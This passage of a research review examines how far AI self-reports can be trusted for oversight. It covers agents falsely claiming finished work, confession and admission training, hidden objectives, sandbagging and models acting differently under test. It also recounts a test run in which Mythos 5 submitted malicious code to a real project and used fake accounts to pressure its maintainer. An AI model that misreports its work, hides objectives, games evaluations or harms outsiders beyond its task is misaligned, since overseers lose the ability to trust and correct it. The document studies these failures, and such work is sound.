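6. It uploaded the work to the right place and confirmed that the conflicts were gone.

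The tests and the upload were real, so someone who checked only for signs of work would have believed the report. Yang and colleagues found this pattern repeatedly. After a user challenged a report, resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, although the median time was 5.6 minutes.

To estimate how common the problem is, they took one report from each session in a separate random sample. Of 435 work reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more. The share of individual claims that were unfaithful is lower, because a report can make many claims. The accuracy figures they give for their automatic detector imply that about one in five of the claims they could check was unfaithful.

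In most cases, the record contained evidence against the unfaithful claim, and a model could find it. Given the reports and the preceding records, GPT-6 Astra found 59.7% of unfaithful claims when asked only to look for them. With a procedure based on the four categories, it found 87.0%, and 90.9% of its flags were correct.

### What complaints show about frequency

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and used a language model to find descriptions of agents departing from what their users expected. They identified 6,623 such failures and sorted them into 23 categories. Agents misreporting their own actions made up 10.3%, the fourth-largest category. One user, for example, found that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported that it had.

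The 10.3% is a share of complaints. It doesn't measure how often agents misreport their actions, because nobody knows how many accurate reports the same users received. It also can't reliably show which failures are more common, because users may notice some more often than others. Suppose two faults each occur in 100 tasks, and users notice the first 90 times and the second 10 times. If they complain equally often about the faults they notice, the first will appear nine times as common.

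Mittal and colleagues described the failures to 73 experienced users and asked which they had encountered. Ranking the failures by number of complaints had almost no correlation (0.03) with ranking them by the share of users who had encountered them. Excessive flattery or apology made up only 1.3% of complaints, but 13 of the 16 people asked about it had experienced it. The second ranking is rough because only 14 to 17 people rated each failure, and it doesn't measure how often they encountered it.

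Users also expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice, and they considered misreported actions both serious and hard to notice. Users don't complain about false claims they believe, but their complaints can still show what kinds of failure exist, including kinds that researchers hadn't thought to test.

Yang and colleagues' collection of known failures has a similar limitation. Overstated success may account for most of them because users discover it when something doesn't work, while a wrong explanation of a successful repair can easily go unnoticed. Their random sample is a better basis for estimating frequency because it includes reports that nobody challenged. But it comes from developers who chose to publish their logs, and the researchers could not settle every claim, so the 37% figure applies to those reports and not to all coding agents.

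### Honest error, careless summary and concealment

A false report can arise in at least three ways. In an honest error, the model misreports what happened because it misunderstood it. In a careless summary, it has the information it needs but doesn't check it, and instead writes what usually follows such a task. In deliberate concealment, it has identified a fault in its work and omits or denies it to mislead. A false claim such as "I read all the files" could come from any of the three.

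Smyth and colleagues compare the report with the record, without trying to separate these causes or infer intent. A model that has opened one proof out of 240 is unlikely to have miscounted, but it could have produced a stock phrase about complete coverage without checking. They suggest two ways training could produce such phrases, neither of which requires a plan to deceive. Graders may reward convincing summaries because they can't tell them from real work. Or the training tasks may have been easy enough that models always did what they reported, so training never distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it.

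The researchers also describe errors about material that the agent did read. Given a single proof with a faulty step, some agents restated the step in its correct form and approved it. They reported that every step had a justification, although the faulty one had none. The researchers suggest, only as an interpretation, that the agents recognised a familiar argument instead of checking the proof they were given. This would be closer to honest error or carelessness than to concealment.

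Changing the question is another way to investigate the cause. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (Rocchia, 2026) used artificial logs in which an agent makes a narrow database query and then a broader one whose results never arrive. Answering the user's final question requires the broader results. GPT-5.6-sol said yes for all 110 logs when asked directly whether any results were missing. When it was asked only to answer the user's question for 100 of those logs, it did not mention the missing results in 73 of its answers.

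A model inclined to answer "yes" could also score 110 out of 110, so the direct question isn't conclusive. Adding "Be honest in your response." to the request was a better test, and it reduced the omissions from 73 to 9. In matching logs where the broader query did return, the model never falsely reported missing data. It could therefore tell the two kinds of log apart, and most of its omissions did not come from an inability to notice the gap. Even with the added sentence, however, it usually mentioned the gap as a caveat and still answered from the old data.

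Rocchia also asked the model to attach a structured record with a section for unresolved items. For about 70% of the logs, the model wrote in this record that nothing was open while the query was still pending. It mentioned the gap in the record only when it also mentioned it in its answer, so the record revealed nothing new. The model was reading logs of actions it had not taken, which limits what the experiment shows about reports on its own work. The experiment also can't distinguish carelessness from concealment, since a reminder to be honest might make a model check more thoroughly as well as disclose more.

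Reasoning that a model writes before acting gives more direct evidence, but it isn't always conclusive. *Trilemma* (2026) examines agents that face a conflict between honesty, confidentiality and completing a task. In its main experiment, 20 agents acknowledged in their reasoning that a claim was false and sent it anyway. Before sending it, 18 of them explained away their doubt, and 12 of those ended up treating the claim as true. An overseer who saw only the end of the reasoning would mistake those 12 cases for honest errors.

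*AgentSWE* (2026), which tests coding agents on building other agents, suggests that admissions of partial completion or failure deserve more trust than claims of success. It found nine final reports that the records contradicted, and all nine claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. These errors made the agents look better, as did the understated rates in Blandfort and Pawar's study.

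### Rewarding a separate confession

Smyth and colleagues note that after OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its actions, the company trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports on 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

OpenAI has since tested another method, which it calls confessions (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*). The model first answers as usual and earns a reward for the answer. It then writes a confession, which lists what a good answer should have achieved, whether the first answer achieved it, and any uncertainties. A separate judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting to cheating doesn't reduce the reward for the original answer.

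The judge can make mistakes, so a model could try to fool it twice. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty will usually be easier. Suppose a coding task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance. Training will favour the trick. In the confession, let v be the chance that the judge accepts an honest admission and d the chance that it accepts a false denial. Honesty earns more on average whenever

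v > d

If a denial also has a 50% chance of success, an honest admission only has to convince the judge more than half the time. This should be achievable because the model can point to the trick, so the judge only has to check one claim instead of searching the whole answer for faults.

They tested the argument with a judge that was bad at counting. One task asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences regardless of their length, and the judge became worse at detecting failures as training went on. The same judge graded the confessions, but their accuracy still rose to nearly 100%. In their example, the model reported in its confession that the answer did not meet the word counts despite the labels.

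After training, models were also more likely to admit bad behaviour in other kinds of test. Training made little difference where no bad behaviour had occurred, since the model already tended to deny it or not mention it. This matters because models can also make false admissions. *Did you lie?* (2026) found that Llama-3.3-70B admitted to four traits it had never been trained to have, such as inventing citations, on 17.5 to 20% of relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

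The results were weaker in a test of sandbagging, where a score above 50% would prevent the model's release. After training, the model seemed to get worse at confessing to sandbagging. Barak and colleagues read the apparent failures and found that most were borderline cases, in which the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay below the threshold. An overseer would need that reason to distinguish sandbagging from an ordinary mistake.

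The training also works less well on honest errors. Models failed to confess more often when they had been confused than when they had misbehaved intentionally, presumably because a confused model has not detected its error. Barak and colleagues add that a model may confess honestly to what it is asked about but not to problems that nobody thought to ask about.

They suggest that a model confessing to its own work may have an advantage over an outside reader, because its internal states from the task are still available to it. They had not yet tested whether a model reports more accurately on its own transcripts than on another model's, so accurate confessions could come entirely from reading the transcript.

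### Training on admitted mistakes

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, used a much simpler method on GPT-4.1. They wrote 385 school-level questions and made two training examples from each. In one, the assistant answers correctly and, when asked, confirms that the answer was true. In the other, it gives a false answer and then admits this. The 770 examples contain no agents, tools or secret aims.

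They then gave the trained model tasks of 20 to 150 turns, with instructions to pursue a hidden objective and keep it confidential. For instance, while arranging travel, it had to book only American Airlines flights, even when they cost far more. In a control condition, the model had no hidden objective. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had one.

They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of hidden objectives that the model admits (recall) with the share of its admissions that are true (precision):

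F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The original GPT-4.1 never admitted a hidden objective, so it scored 0. The trained model averaged 0.98 across four tasks and falsely admitted a hidden objective in at most 1% of control cases. Follow-up questions recovered 28% to 100% of the objective's details from the trained model, depending on the task, and none from the original. On three of the four tasks, giving the trained model an innocent cover story to tell did not reduce the share of details recovered.

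Training on quiz answers generalised a long way here, but the model's admissions are narrower than a report on its work. Li and colleagues counted an admission as correct if the instructions contained a hidden objective, whether or not the model had achieved it. The objective was also written in the model's context, so the experiment tests whether the model will disclose something it can read, not whether it can discover an aim instilled by training. This is the only experiment here in which the false answers are clearly concealment, because the original model denied objectives that were in its context. But the researchers had told it to conceal them, whereas agents that overstate what they have done have no such instructions.

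Part of the improvement may come from disobedience, since the model had to break an instruction to admit the objective. On a separate test of conflicts between developer and user instructions, the trained model followed the developer's 61% of the time, down from 72%. It also still pursued hidden objectives about as successfully as before. *Split Personality Training* (2026) raises a related concern about this method and confessions, which is that both train the weights the model uses for ordinary tasks. It instead trains an honest reporter in a separate adapter that is switched off during the task, so the training can't change how the model does the task.

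Li and colleagues also tried two variations of the training. In the first, they trained the model to admit false answers already in the text, but not to give them, and it no longer revealed any details of its hidden objectives. In the second, they used hard questions that the model consistently got wrong. Training it to call those answers false, which was correct but contradicted what it apparently believed, removed most of the benefit, while training it to call them true restored much of it. The method therefore seems to teach a model to say what it believes about its answers, so it would not correct an agent that mistakenly believes it has finished the job.

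## Using self-reports to oversee models

The overseer of a model has to decide whether to release it, which of its answers to check and whether to accept its work. A self-report is useful if it improves one of those decisions. A model that always says it would not misbehave may be right about most kinds of bad behaviour, but the overseer learns nothing from its answer if a worse model would have said the same.

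### What a denial is worth

Suppose an overseer asks 1,000 models whether they would misuse a tool under pressure, and 100 of them would. Of those 100, 90 say they would not. Of the 900 that would behave well, 855 (95%) say the same. Of the 945 models that deny it, 90 would misuse the tool, so a denial lowers the risk only from 10% to 9.5%. Of the 55 that say they would misuse it, 10 are right, so an admission raises the risk to about 18%.

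In general:

Risk after a denial = b·m / [b·m + (1 − b)·h]

In this formula, b is the share of models that misbehave, m is the share of misbehaving models that deny misbehaving, and h is the share of other models that deny misbehaving. The table uses b = 10% and h = 95% throughout.

| Misbehaving models that deny it (%) | Risk after a denial (%) | Risk after an admission (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
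| 90 | 9.5 | 18.2 |
| 60 | 6.6 | 47.1 |
| 30 | 3.4 | 60.9 |

When m equals h, as in the first row, neither answer changes the estimated risk. Blandfort and Pawar found something close to this for misuse under pressure, where the models that used the forbidden tool denied using it just as the others did. Asking again wouldn't help much, because the models in that study gave much the same answers each time. If each answer were independent, ten denials from the same model would lower the estimate in the original example to about 6%.

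The overseer can't learn m from the model under test, so they need to estimate it by putting the same question to models already known to misbehave, such as models with planted tendencies. Even then, a model that acquired a tendency in ordinary training may deny it more or less readily than one that researchers trained to have it. The risk after an admission also depends on the starting risk. If only 1% of models misbehaved, there would be about 50 false admissions for every true one, so an admission would raise the risk to just 2%.

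### Which reports suit which decisions

Different uses need different kinds of self-report, and none of the self-reports in the table is reliable enough to use without the check listed beside it.

| Use | Report with the best support | Check it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Screening a model before release | Answers about AI agents in general, with the exact test items in view | Measured rates for this model, or for a similar one if testing is impossible |
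| Routing uncertain cases to people | Confidence or predicted refusal on single short requests | Error rates at each confidence level, including the highest |
| Finding unknown tendencies in an audit | Descriptions from a model with a trained reporting adapter | A behavioural test of each tendency it reports |
| Reviewing finished work | Admissions of gaps or failures, and answers from a trained reporter | The record of commands and results |

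For screening, the best-supported report is a model's answer about AI agents in general, rather than about itself. Blandfort and Pawar found that when models had only a description of the situation, these answers had an average correlation of +0.16 with the models' behaviour, compared with +0.04 for answers about themselves. Once the researchers accounted for how other models behave, the models' answers about themselves added nothing detectable. Where a developer can't test a model directly, Blandfort and Pawar recommend using a similar model's measured rates or asking about AI agents in general. Neither substitute will reveal a fault unique to the new model, which is one of the main things a developer wants to find before release.

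Self-reports can also mislead a buyer who is choosing between models. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) had 12 models check their own inferences about users for conclusions that went too far, and compared the results with a separate judge's ratings. A buyer who chose the model with the lowest self-reported rate of such conclusions would have picked Qwen3-8B, which reported 13.0% but had the highest rate according to the judge, 48.7%. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.60, though that figure is very uncertain with only 12 models. The pattern may arise because some models apply a stricter standard to themselves than others do.

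Predicted refusals and stated confidence can help reviewers find likely errors, but some models' errors are concentrated among their most confident answers. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports finding a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. A system that sends only low-confidence answers to people would miss these cases, so reviewers should also check a random sample of the confident answers. The sample has to be fairly large, because even if reviewers find no errors in 100 answers, the true error rate could be as high as about 3%.

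An auditor looking for unknown tendencies can tolerate more false reports, since following one up may only waste a test. Introspection adapters produce many false reports, but they have also revealed hidden behaviours that models didn't report without them. An auditor can use the adapters' reports to decide what to test next. The absence of a report is much weaker evidence, because the adapters also miss many behaviours.

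An overseer reviewing finished work usually has a record to check the model's report against, but a convincing report can still make them doubt a correct warning. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative experiment in which automatic graders marked some of Claude Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating. The model's own account of those solutions made the graders seem wrong, but closer inspection showed that the code used slightly different numbers from the ones the model had stated, which changed what the solutions did.

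### Training a separate observer

Records of commands can't settle some questions, such as whether a model changed its moral judgement to please a user. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tests a way to get better answers to these. The researchers added a third role, the "observer", to Qwen3.6-27B, alongside the user and the assistant. The observer answers questions about the assistant, and the researchers reward it only for accuracy.

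The researchers first trained the observer on equal numbers of two kinds of question. In the first, the observer sees a prompt and predicts something about the assistant's response, and the researchers take the correct answer from five sampled responses. In the second, the assistant has responded under a hidden instruction, such as to speak like a pirate, and the observer infers the trait from the response. They then trained the observer further, rewarding it for predicting how edits to the prompt would change the assistant's behaviour.

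They then tested the observer on five evaluations that were not part of its training, including tests of sycophancy, lying under pressure and reward hacking. The table shows how well each method separated transcripts with the behaviour from those without it.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trained observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant given the same training | 0.877 |
| Assistant given general honesty training | 0.864 |
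| More capable outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Original assistant, asked directly | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small, trained on the observer's data | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, trained on the observer's data | 0.647 |

The last two models are larger than Qwen and were trained on the same data as the observer, but they didn't share the assistant's weights. The observer's advantage over them is evidence of privileged access, which Barak and colleagues had not yet tested for in their work on confessions. But both models also did much worse than the outside model that only read the transcript. The training may have suited them badly, which would exaggerate the observer's advantage.

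When the observer reasoned before stating a probability, its score fell to 0.823, about the same as the 0.822 that a much larger model scored by reading the transcripts. The study covers only one model, and its reward-hacking test has only 40 cases. It also didn't test the observer on models with hidden objectives, so the method still needs checking against records and known cases of misbehaviour.

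### An attack on a real project

A 2026 case shows how a model's answer to a direct question can differ from its behaviour during a task. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations.

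*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, October 2026) describes the most severe run, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. AISI states that no real-world harm resulted. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI discovered the incident after its security team detected unusual data transfers leaving its research systems.

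To study the model's behaviour further, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the moment just before it submitted the code. On a long task, an agent's earlier context is often replaced by a summary. The researchers edited this summary to add up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then did two things separately:

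- They let the model continue the task for up to 50 turns, with simulated responses to its commands and no access to the real internet.
- They asked it directly whether attacking would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the test.

With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

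Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Opus 5.5 didn't attack, possibly in part because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested. When the researchers instead asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

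These answers were judgements of harm, and the researchers didn't ask the models what they would do next. A model could correctly judge that an attack would hurt someone and also correctly predict that it would carry on. The case therefore shows that an overseer can't assume a model will hold back because it correctly judges an action to be harmful. It isn't evidence that models predict their own actions badly.

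One possible explanation is that the question made the models consider harm to real people or systems, which they often ignored during the task. When they attacked, they explicitly reasoned about such harm in only 11 to 57% of runs, depending on the model. Järviniemi and colleagues also suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model reached conclusions that would let it finish the task. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers use such files. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

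The timing of the question also affected the answer. As Mythos 5 continued with the task, it answered more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this. An overseer who asked only at the start could get a more accurate answer than one who asked later, when the model was closer to causing harm.

### How the signal can fail

Researchers have observed several ways self-reports mislead. Models describe themselves more favourably than they describe AI agents in general, and their answers can change with the question's wording or the model's settings. For example, Blandfort and Pawar found that Claude Sonnet 5 answered one question about misuse with reasoning switched on but refused it with reasoning switched off.

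Checking self-reports with an AI judge can hide errors that the judge and the model share. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, found that models' reports of their responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with AI judges' ratings of their behaviour but at only 0.18 with people's ratings. A judge may also favour models from its own family. *Section 4b: Alignment Assessment*, an outside summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes a test of whether Claude models rate transcripts more highly when told that Claude wrote them. The effect was measurable in Haiku 4.5 but below 0.2 points on a 10-point scale in Mythos Preview. Overseers can reduce both problems by having people rate a sample of the behaviour.

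Behaviour can also change after a model has reported on it. Researchers have seen this when they fine-tune a model on its own record, and a change of setting may have a similar effect. In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in an environment designed to tempt it. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. For the older Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single environment, but it suggests that a report that is accurate for behaviour under test could be wrong for ordinary use.

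Strategic misreporting is harder to establish. It means giving a false report because of the effect it will have, such as denying a tendency in order to avoid retraining. Models have knowingly made false statements in experiments, including when researchers told them to conceal an objective. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that models differ in how willing they are to report their own misbehaviour, and that the less willing ones disable monitoring more often. These findings don't show that models' ordinary denials are strategic, because a model may also deny a habit it doesn't know it has.

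An overseer could look for strategic misreporting by varying what the model is told will happen if it admits to a tendency. If a model with a known tendency admitted it when nothing was at stake but denied it when told that admitting it would delay its release, ignorance alone couldn't explain the difference. The model might still be responding to the tone of the prompt, so the test would also need a version with equally serious wording but no consequences for the model.

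Developers might also train models to give reassuring reports without making them behave better. If a developer penalises admissions, a model can avoid the penalty by misbehaving less or by admitting less. In the invented example, suppose that 30 of the 100 misbehaving models deny it at first and that training raises this to 90. All 100 still misbehave, but admissions fall from 115 to 55, which looks like progress, and a denial is now almost no evidence of good behaviour.

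*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* recommends against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer, although the study didn't observe this. OpenAI designed its confession method to avoid this problem. The experiments with injected concepts in Gemma suggested that ordinary training may already suppress some true reports.

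### Self-reports in system cards

A system card is a developer's report on a model and the tests the developer has run on it. Anthropic's recent cards use self-reports most directly in assessing model welfare, which concerns whether a model has experiences or interests that matter morally. *Section 5: Model Welfare Assessment*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview card's welfare section, lists automated and manual interviews, tests of which tasks the model prefers, and monitoring of its apparent emotions during use.

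Comparing these sources can reveal differences. In interviews, Opus 5 rated its own sentiment among the highest of any model Anthropic had evaluated, while its apparent emotions in training, deployment and audits were neutral to mildly positive. The two measures may not use comparable scales, so the difference isn't clear evidence that the interviews were too positive.

Some of the model's answers can't be checked against a measure of its behaviour. In *Claude Opus 5: Model Welfare*, thezvi recounts that Opus 5 put the chance that it was a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests matter for their own sake, at 41%. After it received internal documents and a draft of the system card, its estimate fell to between 15 and 35%. New information can reasonably change an estimate, but a reader who saw only one of these figures wouldn't know how much it depended on what the model had just read.

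Researchers can test a model's preferences by observing what it chooses. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then begin the one they chose. The models strongly avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome, a form of sycophancy that wouldn't show up in the answers they did give. The researchers note that Claude system cards also report preferences revealed by choices, but on only five dimensions, such as difficulty and helpfulness.

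For alignment, the cards rely heavily on behavioural audits and monitoring, which have their own weaknesses. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, an investigator using interpretability tools found signs that the model's awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If it made the model behave better during the audit, a self-report that agreed with the audit could also be wrong about how the model behaves in ordinary use.

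Anthropic also asks Claude to comment on the company's safety case, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Such a review could point out a gap in the argument, which people can then verify. Claude's agreement with the conclusion would be weaker evidence, since a model with an undetected fault might agree too.

### Whether to keep asking

An overseer can ask a model about hundreds of situations in the time it would take to build a realistic test of one. The questions can cover situations that would be dangerous or impossible to stage. The answers can also help the overseer decide which tests to build, even when they are poor estimates of how often a behaviour occurs.

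What a model writes while working can be similarly useful. Järviniemi and colleagues ran 100 simulated scenarios to see how often models would attack outsiders during a cybersecurity exercise. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. But when GPT-5.5 held back, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, not the harm or the limits of the task. This suggests testing it again with the obstacles removed, which an overseer wouldn't have known to do from the 0% rate alone. The reasoning may be misleading, so an overseer would still have to run the new test to see whether the model attacks.

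The case against relying on self-reports is strongest when they replace tests. In the invented example where 90% of misbehaving models deny misbehaving, an overseer who can test only 55 of the 1,000 models should choose the 55 that admit it. That would find 10 of the misbehaving models, while testing 55 at random would find an average of 5.5. If the overseer instead skipped testing and released every model that denied misbehaving, 90 of the 100 misbehaving models would be released.
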